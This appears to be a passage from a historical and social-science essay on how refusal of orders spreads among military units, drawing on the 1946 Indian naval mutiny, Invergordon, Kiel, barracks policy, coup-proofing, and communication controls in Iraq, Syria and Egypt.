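Wireless carried the news fastest and farthest. Talwar's ratings radioed news of their strike to everyone within range, according to Open Magazine's *The Other Mutiny*. The minesweeper Kathiawar was on a goodwill cruise when its ratings heard about Bombay and Karachi by wireless, while their officers knew nothing. On 22 February the ratings confined the officers to the wardroom and turned the ship towards Karachi. Davies points out that the navy had recruited well-educated men to operate its signalling equipment, and that they used their skills to inform other ships directly.

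Sailors without a friend in signals could also hear about the strike, because All India Radio reported it on 19 February. The crews in the Andaman Islands heard about it from that station, the BBC and wireless messages. They also heard Godfrey's threat. He later told the Commission that he had aimed it mainly at the mutineers in Bombay who had their guns trained on shore establishments, but it caused considerable unrest on all seven ships in the Andamans.

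Later events there suggest that hearing the news was only part of the process. On the morning after the broadcast, the ratings of one ship, the Kistna, stopped work, and men in a motor-boat toured the harbour asking the other crews to join. That evening, ratings from several ships attended a concert on the Deccan. One interrupted it to say that it was shameful to be enjoying themselves while their brothers in Bombay were being killed. The next day all seven crews refused orders. This sequence fits a complex contagion, though a single case cannot show that the concert was necessary.

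In Bombay, personal contact mattered more. The commander of Castle Barracks had almost talked his men out of striking when a rating from another establishment arrived and asked them to follow him, and more than 200 did. About 2,000 ratings went to the breakwater and called on the ships' crews to join. When the Assam's ratings hoisted a flag of the Indian National Congress, the main nationalist party, ratings on the Sind and the Mahratta saw it and refused work too.

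Some of this contact was coercive. A crowd of 250 to 300 ratings broke into an anti-submarine school, where some of the men joined willingly and a couple were dragged out against their will. In Karachi, the boys at a radar school, HMIS Chamak, resisted a crowd of strikers before giving in. In a list of who stopped work and when, people who joined under pressure look the same as people who joined willingly once enough others had.

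Rumour mostly spread alarm. Talwar's new commander set out for Castle Barracks with three members of the strike committee and came back alone. Rumours circulated until the committee's president returned that evening. After radio news that British destroyers were on their way, the committee sent one ship out so hurriedly that its gangway was still out. The ship was back at its berth within about two hours. Rumour may have kept crews agitated, but none of the refusals outside Bombay listed in the table seems to have begun with a false report.

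Civilians gave the strikers food and cheered them through the streets, and 30,000 mill workers joined a general strike on 22 February. The strikers had also counted on support from political leaders, and many began to have second thoughts when Vallabhbhai Patel of the Congress refused it. Open Magazine's *The Last Mutiny* describes Patel losing his temper when the committee's president asked him to put a promise of no victimisation in writing. News of surrender spread through the same links as news of refusal, and the Kathiawar's ratings let their captain resume command after hearing that the Hindustan had surrendered at Karachi.

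The navy may have removed a barrier to refusal by deliberately mixing sailors of different religions and regions, a policy that its chief of personnel told the Commission was "amongst the best things we have done". Davies argues that mixing weakened communal identities and encouraged sailors to see themselves as Indians. In June 1944, Muslim sailors at one establishment had revolted to demand a mosque, but most other crews did not share the complaint and the protest stayed local. In 1946, ratings at the training school HMIS Shivaji raised the flags of both the Congress and the Muslim League.

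Trust matters more where talking is dangerous. On ships that carried captured soldiers of the Indian National Army, which had fought beside Japan against the British, sailors began to ask each other about the prisoners. One sailor, Biswanath Bose, later recalled answering only two or three questions in ten because he was still working out how loyal his colleagues were. The Syrian soldiers whom Koehler, Ohl and Albrecht studied also relied on close contacts when deciding whether to desert. Once thousands of ratings were marching through Bombay, a stranger's invitation could be enough to draw someone in. Refusal may therefore spread through different ties at the start than it does later.

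### Who stayed out

Heritage Times names the frigate Shamsher as the only ship or establishment in Bombay that did not join the mutiny. Its Indian commander, Lieutenant Krishnan, used a diversionary signal to take it out of harbour on the evening of 18 February, before the crowds reached the breakwater, and persuaded the crew not to mutiny. Distance and persuasion probably both helped, but nobody can now say how much each contributed. An Indian officer's word was not enough at Talwar, where the ratings shouted down Kohli and another Indian lieutenant. At Cochin, the shore establishment Venduruthy also seems to have stayed out, although accounts disagree. The crew of a ship there struck for a day.

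Some of the soldiers sent to suppress the mutiny also sympathized with it. At Castle Barracks, Indian troops of the Mahratta Light Infantry hesitated when a British major ordered them to fire on the ratings, and eventually fired 18 rounds, most into the ground. British soldiers of the Leicestershire Regiment then took over. At Delhi, however, a platoon of Gurkhas arrested 38 ratings, and at Jamnagar the strikers surrendered after a platoon of Sikhs arrived. The reluctance in Bombay did not become a general refusal by the army that week, though several army mutinies followed, including one at a signals training centre at Jubbulpore.

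### Contagion or a common cause

Units that refuse one after another may share a grievance, as the crews at Invergordon and Rosyth did in 1931. Linked units tend to be alike, because the things that create ties, such as training together or coming from the same towns, also give people similar opinions and complaints. If two linked units refuse, one may have influenced the other, or they may have acted independently for the same reason. The order in which they refuse does not show which happened, because some people take longer than others to act on the same news.

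Suppose morale in a port is bad half the time. When it is bad, each of two ships has a 50% chance of refusing orders, whatever the other does. When it is good, neither refuses. Each ship then refuses a quarter of the time. But if one has refused, morale must be bad, so the chance that the other refuses is 50%. An observer who could not measure morale would find that each ship was twice as likely as usual to refuse when the other did. Yet neither ship influences the other, so cutting every tie between them would not change how often they refuse.

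The telegraphists of 1946 illustrate the problem. They had the best links to other stations, but they were also better educated than most sailors, and one of them told the Commission that communication ratings in particular had kit-bags full of Indian National Army literature and gramophone records. If telegraphists in distant stations were quick to refuse, it may have been because they heard first or because they were already the most willing.

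A plan made in advance would be another common cause. Godfrey told the Commission that the mutineers' wireless organisation must have taken some time to work out, and that Chamak had been ready and waiting for a signal from Bombay. His claim about Chamak is hard to believe, since the boys there at first tried to keep the strikers out. British officers also wondered why the strikers had party flags ready. Lieutenant Mahendra Pal Singh replied that ratings had made them on board from pieces of other flags, and that there had been no plan. Kapoor believes that a small group did plan the mutiny, in a civilian couple's flat in Bombay from late 1945, but that group could have planned only the start.

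The best evidence of influence would come from cases where chance decided who had contact with whom. If a navy assigned ships to berths by lot, those beside a refusing ship would on average have the same grievances as the others, so a difference in refusal rates would point to influence. A chance radio failure could serve the same purpose. Where contact was not left to chance, timing can help distinguish influence from shared grievances. If a shared grievance is the whole explanation, refusals should follow the event that caused it, such as a pay cut, whether or not units have heard about each other, but if units influence one another, refusals should follow news of other refusals.

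By this test, much of the spread in 1946 came from influence. Davies counts nine separate mutinies on the navy's ships between 1942 and 1945, each over specific grievances, and none spread to the whole service. Bad food and abusive officers had been problems for years by 1946, so they cannot explain why men at stations from Calcutta to Aden refused within the same few days. More recent changes, such as the end of the war and overcrowding in barracks, were also months old by then. On the ship Clive, the telegraphists struck on 19 February and the seamen and stokers only the next day, although they all served under the same officers.

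The clearest case is Valsura, a training school at Jamnagar with about 300 ratings. They met and passed resolutions on 21 February but kept working. On 24 February, after the mutiny had ended in Bombay, a news broadcast mentioned that Valsura had not joined. The ratings felt this made them look unsympathetic to their colleagues, and they struck the next day. By then joining could not win the strike, and numbers would not protect them. They acted because of what other sailors had done and what those sailors might think of them.

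The cause at Karachi is less clear. Ratings there knew about Bombay, but the Hindustan's crew walked off after receiving an order to sail, and they demanded the removal of their own first lieutenant for insulting behaviour. Spence argues that motives varied across the navy and that no single set of causes explains every unit. The Commission concluded that the mutiny would not have happened without widespread discontent. According to *Indian Naval Mutiny*, a Reuters report from January 1947, the Commission also thought the catastrophe might never have happened if senior officers had reasserted their authority early and handled the complaints sympathetically. These findings are compatible, because a shared grievance can make units ready to refuse while news of other refusals determines when they do.

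### What a shared cause means for a firebreak

A firebreak blocks influence that passes through ties between units, but in 1946 a good deal of the influence did not need such ties. Ratings in the Andaman Islands who listened to the BBC were in the position of Granovetter's crowd, where everyone responds to the total number who have acted. A blocked node between two ships cannot stop both from hearing the same broadcast. One bulletin can also report that dozens of ships have refused, which may be enough to reach many people's thresholds at once. It shows a sailor that he would not be refusing alone, though it does not provide the independent confirmation that comes from several friends.

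Automated signalling would have removed both the first group to strike and the fastest private channel between stations. It might have delayed the refusals at Aden and on the Kathiawar. It would have done less in Bombay, where crowds of strikers spread the mutiny along the waterfront on foot. Public radio would still have reached the other ports.

When units share a grievance, refusal can also start in many places. Suppose a firebreak separates one refusing unit from 20 others, and nothing can cross it. If each of the 20 has a 1% chance of starting to refuse on its own, the chance that at least one does is about 18%. If worse conditions raise each unit's chance to 5%, that chance rises to about 64%. Refusal that starts on the far side can then spread along the remaining ties among those units, which the firebreak does not block.

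At most, a firebreak can keep at work the units that would refuse only because others had. If 15 of 20 units refuse, and ten of them would have done so anyway, a perfect barrier around each unit would keep the other five at work. A ruler who attributed all 15 refusals to contagion would expect to prevent nearly all of them, and would discover the mistake only when the order went out.

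## Separating units: dispersal, barracks and rival forces

Commanders who feared that refusal would spread have sent ships to different ports, housed soldiers away from civilians and set up second forces to balance the first. Each measure cuts ties between people, but most also put people in new places, where they form ties that can matter more than the old ones.

### Invergordon: an order to go home

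At Invergordon in September 1931, 12,000 men were aboard twelve capital ships, the navy's largest. The crews already had few ways to reach each other. Carew's *The Invergordon Mutiny, 1931* describes how men from different ships met ashore in the naval canteen on three successive days. After the third evening, each crew had to rely on what it could see and hear from its own ship.

The battleship Valiant was due to sail first, on the Tuesday morning. When the other crews saw that it was not ready, men cheered throughout the fleet. For the rest of the mutiny, cheers carried only between neighbouring ships. The men gathered on the forecastle, the deck at the bow. Eight ships lay in a line with their bows pointing the same way, so it was hard to signal by lamp from one forecastle to another. Any officer who knew Morse code could also have read the message. But small boats on routine errands brought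 threats to the crew of the York, who were still working, and the crew decided to do whatever the flagship's men did.

By the second day this isolation was working against the mutineers. The captain of the Valiant sensed that some of his crew were frightened and wanted to go back to work, and the captain of the Nelson noticed that his men distrusted the other crews' intentions. At 2.45 that afternoon the Admiralty, which ran the navy, ordered the ships to their home ports and promised to look into cases of hardship there. Many sailors suspected a trick to separate the ships so that armed marines could board them. Stokers on the Norfolk fought each other over whether to obey, and a man on the Nelson lashed an anchor cable to stop the ship leaving. But the Valiant's crew were back at work by seven, and the first ships sailed at half past nine.

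The mutiny therefore collapsed while the ships were still together. Contact between them even helped to end it, because crews who had wanted to hold out drifted back to work when they saw other ships preparing to sail. If fog had hidden the ships from one another that evening, some crews might have held out longer.

The government had not yet given way on pay. In a letter to the King's private secretary that day, the Naval Secretary, Sir George Chetwode, reported that the minister in charge of the navy had asked the Cabinet to postpone the cuts by a month. The Cabinet refused, because poorer people elsewhere whose incomes it was cutting would have demanded the same. At first the sailors got only an inquiry and a journey home, where they could hope to get leave and see their families. Carew thinks this prospect weakened support for holding out. The government later reconsidered the cuts. The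 minister also announced that the navy would punish nobody, although it discharged 24 men that November.

Dispersal may have helped prevent a second mutiny, since crews in different ports could no longer watch each other. The Admiralty said the 24 had kept agitating in port, but Carew found very little evidence of it. Leave, the inquiry and the hope of better pay would also have made a second mutiny less likely, and there is no way to tell how much each contributed.

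### Kiel: a squadron finds new allies

German admirals tried the same remedy in 1918, with a very different result. In late October they planned a last battle against the much stronger British fleet without the approval of the government, which was negotiating an armistice. Crews off Wilhelmshaven, on the North Sea, refused to take part. On 31 October the fleet's command gave up its plans and dispersed the ships, hoping the men would calm down and officers could get the most rebellious ashore.

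*Die Linie des Aufruhrs* (Kuhl, 2026) reconstructs what happened to the Third Squadron from officers' reports and the few surviving accounts by ordinary sailors. The fleet's chief of staff wanted to send the squadron's five battleships to an anchorage off Cuxhaven. The squadron's commander, Vice Admiral Hugo Kraft, insisted on Kiel, their home port on the Baltic, which they had not visited for nine months. He believed his men needed rest, but his officers had reported that the crews cared much less about leave than about the armistice and the prospect of dying in a pointless battle.

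The crews did calm down on the way. Kuhl thinks this was because the course for Kiel showed them the battle was off, which was all they had wanted. Then, on Kraft's instructions, the captain of the Markgraf arrested 48 of his crew, most of them stokers and sailors who had refused duty. Sailors' delegates later said that officers had promised not to punish anyone, and had made the arrests while the rest of the crew were at battle stations and could not see. After the arrests, the men wanted to free their comrades.

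They brought this new grievance to a city where many people were likely to share it. Kiel held about 50,000 naval personnel, many of whom worked in the shipyards and the port, and its workers had started a national wave of strikes that January. On the evening of 1 November, 200 to 300 men from the squadron met in the trade union hall and sent delegates to ask their captains to release the prisoners. The captains refused. The authorities then closed the hall to sailors, so the next meeting took place on a drill ground. About 600 people came, including submariners, men from shore units and some shipyard workers.

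On 3 November about 5,000 people, roughly 1,000 of them workers, gathered and marched on the prison. Troops blocking the way opened fire and killed at least nine people, according to 1914-1918-online's *Kiel Mutiny* (2016). Thousands more sailors joined the protests the next day, and the city's workers went on strike.

Admiral Wilhelm Souchon, the governor of Kiel, sent for infantry from other towns. *Time Line Sailors' Mutiny (Sailors' Revolt) in Kiel, Germany 1918*, an online chronology, describes how a unit from Rendsburg set out for the naval barracks, but the sailors there took over before it arrived. Karl Artelt, one of the sailors' leaders, probably met the soldiers on the road. He spoke to them, and they marched back. Units from other towns arrived too late, and some of the men changed sides. These soldiers had been stationed far from the mutineers until their commanders brought them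 to Kiel. Souchon agreed to release the prisoners.

He had also demanded that the squadron leave. Kraft hesitated, and Kuhl thinks a harsh telegram from Germany's naval command probably persuaded him. On the afternoon of 4 November, four of the squadron's battleships set out for Travemünde, further along the coast, while the König stayed in dock. The Kronprinz Wilhelm left first, but when its crew saw that the others were not following, they made the captain stop the engines because they did not want the other crews to call them traitors. They went on only after a signal lamp confirmed the rest were coming. A sailor at Invergordon set his officer the same condition 13 years later.

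The naval station's chief of staff estimated that about 1,000 of the squadron's men stayed behind in Kiel, though the König's captain later called this figure much too high. Kraft had kept granting leave almost without a break because he believed it would calm the crews. Kuhl thinks it likely that many of the sailors who turned up in Cologne and Berlin on 5 November came from Kraft's squadron. If so, the leave helped spread the revolt to cities far from the sea.

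The crews off Travemünde were more moderate than the sailors in Kiel. They argued with their officers for several days and sent a delegation to the government in Berlin. They took power from the officers only after the government's representatives sided with the naval command. The squadron returned to Kiel under red flags on 9 November. Sailors in Kiel had set up their first council on 4 November, so distance may have delayed the squadron's crews by a few days. But the crews were never fully isolated, because about 2,000 of them went ashore in Lübeck.

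Kraft's choice of port probably had more effect on where and when the revolution began than on whether it did. Huck (2019), in *High Seas Fleet*, writes that the uprising gained a new character in Kiel because the strong workers' movement there took the sailors' side. Brecht (1966), in *Arnold Brecht on the November Revolution (Retrospective Account, 1966)*, a memoir by a former senior civil servant, contrasts Kiel, where the sailors won, with Wilhelmshaven, where the navy suppressed the rebellion. But the calm in Wilhelmshaven lasted only about a week. Brecht also notes that the revolution in Munich succeeded independently of the sailors. Germany was losing a war, and a revolt could have begun in many places.

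The British and German navies both sent discontented crews to their home ports, but the British mutiny ended and the German one spread. The British had punished nobody when the ships sailed, while the Germans had just made dozens of arrests. The British sailors were also going home in peacetime, whereas the Germans were sailing in the last days of a lost war to a city that had recently had strikes. Because the cases differ in so many ways, comparing them doesn't reveal how much the change in the sailors' contacts mattered in either.

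Thresholds suggest why dispersing people who refuse orders can backfire. Suppose 60 people have refused, and everyone else in the force will refuse after seeing two others do so. If the 60 stay together with no outside ties, nobody else sees a refusal. If they are spread evenly among 60 companies, each company gains one refuser, which is too few. If they are spread among 20 companies, each gains three, and anyone who sees two of them refuse will refuse too. The 60 may also change their minds once most of their contacts are obeying, so the outcome depends on which group influences the other first.

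Kraft instead planned to concentrate unreliable men from all his ships in a penal company at a fort north of Kiel. He had expected to remove 150 to 200 men from the Markgraf on 3 November, but its captain reported sending only 57. The marines assigned to escort them refused at first, and their superiors had to talk them into it.

### Barracks and the ties they replaced

Kiel's garrison had outgrown its barracks, and the navy was housing men in schools, gymnasiums and inns. In eighteenth-century England, soldiers normally lived among civilians. Breihan explains in *Army Barracks in the North East* that local officials assigned them to inns and public houses, whose keepers had to feed and house them at fixed rates. During a seamen's strike in 1792, one local man estimated that South Shields' 160 or 170 public houses could take about three soldiers each. At that rate, a force of 500 would have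 lived scattered through the town in groups of about three.

Many people thought soldiers ought to live among civilians. An 1824 motion in Hansard, the record of British parliamentary debates, quotes the traditional view that soldiers should "live intermixed with the people", without barracks or separate camps, so that citizens and soldiers would be closely connected. Opponents of barracks had long feared that a standing army living apart would threaten English liberty.

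The government came to see the same ties as a danger. The French Revolution had set off mutinies in the French royal army, and British ministers feared similar trouble in the new industrial towns. Early in 1792 they sent Colonel Oliver DeLancey to tour northern towns incognito and report on the discipline of the cavalry, which the government particularly relied on to suppress disorder. DeLancey found most units sound, but he reported that contact with civilians was undermining the loyalty of all of them, and that this was inevitable while soldiers lived in public houses. That July the government ordered cavalry barracks for six towns, including Birmingham, Manchester and Sheffield.

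Many more barracks followed the first six. Queen's Royal Surreys' *Guildford Barracks*, a regimental history page, counts 43 in Great Britain around 1794 and 155 by 1815, and also gives the fear of revolutionary ideas as a motive. Breihan counts more than 200 that the government built, bought or rented from 1792. He gives several other reasons for them. Innkeepers complained about rates parliament had set in the 1690s, local employers wanted cavalry nearby during strikes, and the war with France required troops on the coast all winter. DeLancey's report is good evidence of why the first six were built, but weaker evidence about the rest.

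Barracks removed many of a soldier's daily ties to civilians and added ties to other soldiers. At Berwick, which had one of the country's oldest barracks, six doorways led to 72 soldiers' rooms. By the theorem on cohesive groups, refusal enters a regiment living like this less easily from outside, but can spread quickly if it begins inside. The army also rarely stationed militia regiments in or near their home counties, which, whatever the reason, would have weakened their ties to local people. Breihan explains why the government wanted barracks but does not measure whether they made soldiers more loyal.

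Egypt's riot police, the Central Security Forces, housed their conscripts in large camps. In February 1986, after a rumour that the government would extend their three years of service to four, men from camps near the Giza pyramids rioted, and conscripts elsewhere in Cairo and in other cities followed. The government sent in the army to stop them and later dismissed thousands. Housing the conscripts apart from the public had brought together thousands of men with the same grievance. Smaller camps further apart would have cut some of the ties between them, but conscripts in every camp who heard the rumour would still have had the same reason to revolt.

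### A second force outside the first

The Egyptian government could call on the army because the riot police were a separate organisation. The German admirals had tried something similar within their own fleet. On 30 October 1918 the commanders of the torpedo boats and submarines, who were sure of their crews, offered to use their vessels against the battleships. The admirals agreed that a captain whose crew refused orders would give the men a very short deadline and then hoist a signal, after which the smaller vessels would sink his ship.

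The crew of the battleship Thüringen put out the boiler fires that night and occupied one of the gun batteries. A submarine and several torpedo boats came alongside and threatened to sink the ship, and the crew gave up. Much the same happened on the Helgoland, and the navy arrested about 600 men in all.

It is uncertain whether the torpedo-boat crews would have fired. On 12 November a newspaper printed a letter from a man on one of the boats to his father, describing his helpless anger at aiming guns at his comrades and saying that the crew would never have fired. Kuhl warns that nobody knows who wrote it, and by then the revolution had won, so the writer had good reason to say this. If he was telling the truth, the threat worked only because the men on the Thüringen could not be sure that the crews would hold their fire.

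In Kiel, using a separate force helped the authorities much less. On 2 November they sent a company of marines to break up the meeting on the drill ground and make arrests. According to an informer, some of the marines shouted to the sailors to run away because the marines had orders to catch them. The company surrounded about 70 men, but all of them escaped. Although the marines belonged to a different unit, they evidently sympathised with the people they had come to arrest.

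Rulers can try to prevent this by choosing a second force whose members have little in common with the first. In *Coup-Proofing*, the political scientist James Quinlivan (1999) studied how the governments of Iraq, Syria and Saudi Arabia did so. They kept parallel armies with their own chains of command, and relied on people with family, religious or tribal ties to the ruler. They also set up several security agencies that watched the military and each other. Quinlivan argued that a parallel army must be strong enough to fight disloyal units near the places most important to the regime's survival, but need not be able to defeat the whole regular army.

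A parallel force is separated from the regular army in the network sense, because the two share few commanders and may recruit from different communities. Refusal in the regular army therefore has few personal ties through which to spread to the parallel force. Members of the parallel force may also have higher thresholds for defecting, since they stand to lose more if the ruler falls.

Political scientists use the term "counterbalancing" for using one security force to check another. Erica De Bruin's *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020) draws on data she assembled on presidential guards, militarised police, militias and other security forces in 110 countries over the 50 years from 1960. Coup attempts were less likely to succeed where rulers used such forces to counterbalance the military. De Bruin argues that plotters find it harder to coordinate with people outside their own command, and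 that members of the other forces have reasons to resist a coup. But counterbalancing did not make attempts rarer, and creating a new force outside the military's command raised the risk of an attempt in the following year. Resistance from such a force can also turn a coup into a civil war.

Her evidence is about coups, which differ from refusals to repress a crowd. A coup plotter needs other forces to join in or stand aside, so the ruler benefits if those forces cannot coordinate. Soldiers who refuse to fire on protesters may only have to stay where they are. A presidential guard could threaten them, as the torpedo boats threatened the Thüringen, or it could confront the protesters itself. But a guard small enough to recruit from the ruler's relatives and allies may be too small to confront the protesters.

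### What separation costs

Barriers between forces also block information that commanders need. In Kiel, Souchon ran the naval station but had no authority over Kraft's Third Squadron. Kraft did not tell him the ships were coming until they had reached the canal to the Baltic, too late for the station to send them elsewhere. On the evening of 1 November, Kraft assured another admiral that discipline in his squadron was much better than elsewhere in the fleet. After the drill-ground meeting on 2 November, Souchon pressed harder for the ships to leave, but he could not order them out. They stayed until the afternoon of 4 November, by which time the sailors' revolt had spread far beyond the squadron. A single commander might have made the same mistakes, but he could have corrected them without first persuading a colleague.

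Keeping units apart gives them fewer chances to plan a mutiny together, but it also makes it harder to train them to fight together. In 1931 the British fleet gathered at Invergordon to prepare for exercises, which let men from different ships meet in the canteen and learn that others were as angry as they were. On the first evening of the mutiny the Admiralty was still asking for the exercises to resume as soon as possible, but the next day it sent the ships home.

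Measures like these also show soldiers that their commanders do not trust them. After hearing that men from the Markgraf had boasted of stealing rifles, Kraft ordered his captains to lock up the firearms and remove the rifle bolts. Sailors at the drill-ground meeting were bitter that officers had secretly taken the crews' weapons at night while drawing more pistol ammunition for themselves. De Bruin argues that counterbalancing can provoke new coup attempts partly because it causes resentment within the regular military. Admiral Reinhard Scheer, the head of Germany's naval command, saw a similar risk in using torpedo boats against battleships. He complained to his wife that the local commanders had been too lenient, but admitted that sinking a disobedient ship could have set off a huge revolt.

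## Controlling what soldiers hear and say

Distance does little to isolate units that can still communicate. In 1946 the crews in the Andaman Islands, on the far side of India from Bombay, heard about the Bombay strike by radio. Rulers have therefore tried to control communication as well as where units are stationed. They have forbidden units to talk to each other, blocked outside news from reaching barracks, and shut down the phone and internet networks that soldiers share with civilians.

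These measures cut different links. A ban on talk between units stops one battalion from learning that another is wavering, but soldiers can still talk to their families and the people they live with. A ban on outside news cuts soldiers off from broadcasters and civilians, but not from others in their barracks. A shutdown separates civilians from each other and stops soldiers from using their own phones to reach relatives or friends in other units. The force's own radios normally keep working throughout, because the ruler needs them to give orders.

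### Iraq: commanders who could not call their neighbours

Army units need to communicate with each other to fight, so governments rarely ban this without a strong reason. In *Different Threats, Different Militaries*, the political scientist Talmadge (2016) argues that the reason is usually fear of a coup. Officers who meet to exchange battlefield reports can also plot. A government that fears this will restrict communication between units and spy on its own officers. Reports to headquarters also become less truthful, because officers learn not to send bad news. Talmadge's examples include Iraq under much of Saddam Hussein's rule, Argentina's military government of 1976 to 1983, and the Soviet Union from 1937 to 1941. She tries to explain why governments choose such policies, and leaves open whether the policies prevent coups.

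Under Saddam, commanders needed explicit permission to deal with a neighbouring unit outside their own chain of command, according to a 2007 study by Stephen Hosmer for RAND, an American research institute. They also needed permission from Baghdad to move troops or equipment. Intelligence officers served in units down to battalion level. The security services tapped commanders' phones, homes and cars, and set up fake coup plots to see who would join.

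Suppose a force has ten divisions. If every commander can call every other, 45 pairs can talk directly. If each may speak only to headquarters, ten links remain, and any message between divisions must pass through people the ruler picked for their loyalty. Headquarters can then keep one division's refusal secret from the other nine. Software that relayed orders could do the same.

Informers weakened the remaining ties between officers. Iraq's security services reportedly wanted one officer in five to report on his colleagues, and often had more. At one in five, an officer who spoke frankly to four colleagues picked at random would have a 59% chance of speaking to at least one informer. The fake plots added to the risk, because a colleague who proposed treason might be testing him. Two officers who saw each other every day could therefore both want to refuse an order without ever finding out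 that they agreed.

After the American-led invasion of 2003, senior Iraqi officers described these controls to interviewers. General Hamdani, who commanded the Republican Guard's II Corps, said he invited all the spies to his staff meetings, including those he was not supposed to know about, in case one who had been left out reported a secret meeting. He was not officially allowed to ask two of his own divisions about plans that headquarters had sent them directly. The commander of the I Corps had to use reconnaissance troops to locate the Iraqi units beside him.

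The restrictions stayed in force during the fighting. Hamdani told one interviewer that each level of command planned for itself and that there were no joint battles. RAND found that division commanders did not learn American troops had arrived until their own units ran into them, and that some officers thought an American division was in Iraq when it was not. Many generals believed their government's claim that the invaders were stuck in the south, and were shocked when American troops entered Baghdad.

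Headquarters was no better informed. The commander of one Republican Guard division admitted that he had kept sending false reports to Saddam's son Qusay, who supervised the Guard. "Any commander who spoke the truth would lose his head," he said. On 2 April the defence minister told a meeting of senior officers that Saddam expected the main attack on Baghdad from the north and that they must move their troops to meet it. Hamdani, whose men were already fighting the Americans to the south, objected, but nobody supported him. The others probably kept silent more from fear than from ignorance, but an officer who has heard nothing from neighbouring units also has little evidence to contradict the president.

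These witnesses had lost a war and had good reason to blame Saddam and his family. Iraq would probably have been beaten however freely its generals talked, because its troops were poorly trained, mostly expected to lose, and faced far better weapons. The head of the Al-Nida Division had more freedom and contacted other divisions directly during the war, but his division was on the losing side too. He said he could contact them because he came from Tikrit, Saddam's home region.

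Iraq's earlier war with Iran provides better evidence that such controls make an army fight less well. In *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance*, Talmadge (2013) found that the Iraqi army could fight quite effectively in the later years of that war, and traced the improvement to a change in how Saddam saw the threats he faced. Comparing the same army under the same ruler rules out many other explanations, but it does not show how much of the improvement came from better communication.

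It is harder to judge whether the restrictions protected Saddam. No coup removed him, but he also gave generals cash and cars, promoted relatives, threatened officers with execution and kept rival forces. The restrictions did not prevent desertion in 2003. One adviser to the Al-Quds Army, a militia Saddam created to put down uprisings, said its regiments normally had 300 fighters each but shrank towards zero during the war, mostly through desertion. Soldiers in different units were under the same air attacks and expected the same defeat, so they had reason to leave whether or not they knew that others were leaving. A ban on talking makes a coup difficult because officers have to agree on a plan, but soldiers can desert with much less coordination.

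### Syria: two hours of television every night

Syria's government tried to control what its soldiers believed about the people they were going to face. In July 2011, four months after protests began there, Human Rights Watch published interviews with twelve defectors, eight of them soldiers and four members of the security agencies. All twelve said their superiors had told them they were fighting infiltrators, Islamist extremists and terrorists.

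Ordinary soldiers could not watch television in private, in case they found anti-government news. A conscript in Damascus said officers assembled his unit every evening from eight to ten to watch Dunya TV, a channel owned by a cousin of President Bashar al-Assad. The channel showed people killed in the southern city of Daraa and blamed foreign armed groups. A lieutenant described morning briefings with pictures of dead soldiers. A member of a security agency received leaflets saying that a Saudi prince and a former Lebanese prime minister were paying infiltrators.

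The conscript said that after watching Dunya TV every night his unit firmly believed in the conspiracy. People find a claim more believable when several sources confirm it, as Centola and Macy argued, and these soldiers heard the same story from a television channel, their officers and a leaflet. All three came from the government, but a soldier with no other news could not easily tell that they were not independent. Watching together probably added to the effect, because a conscript with doubts could see everyone around him watching the same programme and might well have assumed that they believed it.

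The men began to doubt the story when the army sent them out to use force. A conscript in the Presidential Guard went to Harasta, a suburb of Damascus, on 18 April, expecting to fight gangs. He found security agents shooting at civilians, including women and children. Officers ordered him and five other soldiers from his unit to fire at the demonstrators from about five metres away. Five of the six, including him, instead ran over to the demonstrators and threw them their weapons. A sniper sent to the town of Izraa said he had been eager to fight the foreign groups he had heard so much about. Then a general told his unit not to shoot at the armed civilians, who were on the government's side, but at the people those civilians were shooting at.

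A government that deceives its soldiers in this way may delay refusal and then make it more sudden. Soldiers in the same truck who would otherwise have developed doubts months apart can all discover the truth at once, when they are together and armed.

Leave was another weak point. Some of the defectors interviewed for Human Rights Watch's *By All Means Necessary!* (2011) said the authorities had detained and tortured them for joining protests while on leave. A soldier who goes home sees who is protesting and hears about it from people he trusts far more than he trusts Dunya TV, and he can tell the others when he returns to barracks. Cancelling leave would prevent this but give the soldiers a new grievance.

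The deception also put the government's own men at risk. Security agents and armed government supporters often worked in plain clothes, and soldiers who had been told to expect armed gangs could take them for the enemy. Two soldiers told Human Rights Watch that their units had fired on these men by mistake. Other defectors said that the security services later put on army clothing to avoid being shot.

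For *By All Means Necessary!*, Human Rights Watch interviewed 63 defectors, 14 of them former officers, in neighbouring countries between May and November 2011. It reports that most of them decided to defect when they discovered that the authorities had misled them, and that defections seemed to be rising steadily. The head of the Free Syrian Army, an opposition armed group, claimed 15,000 defectors by mid-October, while an opposition member put the number in its ranks at a few thousand.

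All the witnesses had defected, so it is hard to tell how much difference the discovery made. Suppose 1,000 soldiers learn that the protesters are unarmed, and 50 of them defect. A researcher who interviews only those 50 will hear from each that he learned the truth before defecting, but will hear nothing from the 950 who learned it and stayed. The interviews also cannot show how many soldiers never believed the official story and obeyed anyway. Some of the witnesses had themselves shot at protesters, which gave them an obvious reason to stress that they were deceived.

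Their accounts suggest that many soldiers kept obeying out of fear after they had stopped believing. In Human Rights Watch's *By All Means Necessary!*, eight defectors describe seeing officers or intelligence agents kill soldiers who refused orders. Conscripts typically stood in front during operations against protesters, with officers and agents behind them. Most of the defectors said they had tried to fire into the air or at people's feet.

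This kind of refusal spares some lives, but it does little to start a cascade. A soldier who shoots over the crowd hopes nobody will notice. If nobody does, the man beside him sees him firing and assumes he is obeying. A whole line of soldiers could be missing on purpose, each believing he was the only one.

### Shutting down the networks everyone uses

Governments usually shut down public networks to stop protesters from organising. Any effect on soldiers is a by-product, and researchers have studied it much less.

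The best-known case is Egypt in 2011. On 28 January, three days after mass protests began, President Hosni Mubarak's government cut off most of the country's internet access and its mobile phones. In *Media Disruption and Revolutionary Unrest* (2014), the political scientist Navid Hassanpour found that protest in Cairo, which had centred on Tahrir Square, spread to many more parts of the city that day. He concluded that the shutdown had helped to spread the unrest.

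Hassanpour suggested several reasons. The shutdown affected even people who had paid no attention to politics, and they could hardly miss it. People who could no longer follow events from home had to go outside to find out what was happening or look for their relatives. Protesters who could not coordinate across the city organised locally, so the police faced many small crowds instead of one large one. He also used a threshold model to show that a more connected network can hold back collective action, because people who can see the whole population mostly see others doing nothing. For the same reason, a soldier who loses contact with a unit that is still obeying orders may be quicker to refuse them.

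Some of the protests' geographical spread on 28 January would have happened without the shutdown, because it was a Friday and organisers had already called for marches from mosques across Cairo after midday prayers. Hassanpour's study is also about protesters, not soldiers. By that evening the crowds had overwhelmed the police and Mubarak had sent in the army, which did not fire on the crowds in Tahrir Square. Mobile phone service returned the next day and the army continued to hold its fire for the following two weeks, so the shutdown probably explains little about what the soldiers did.

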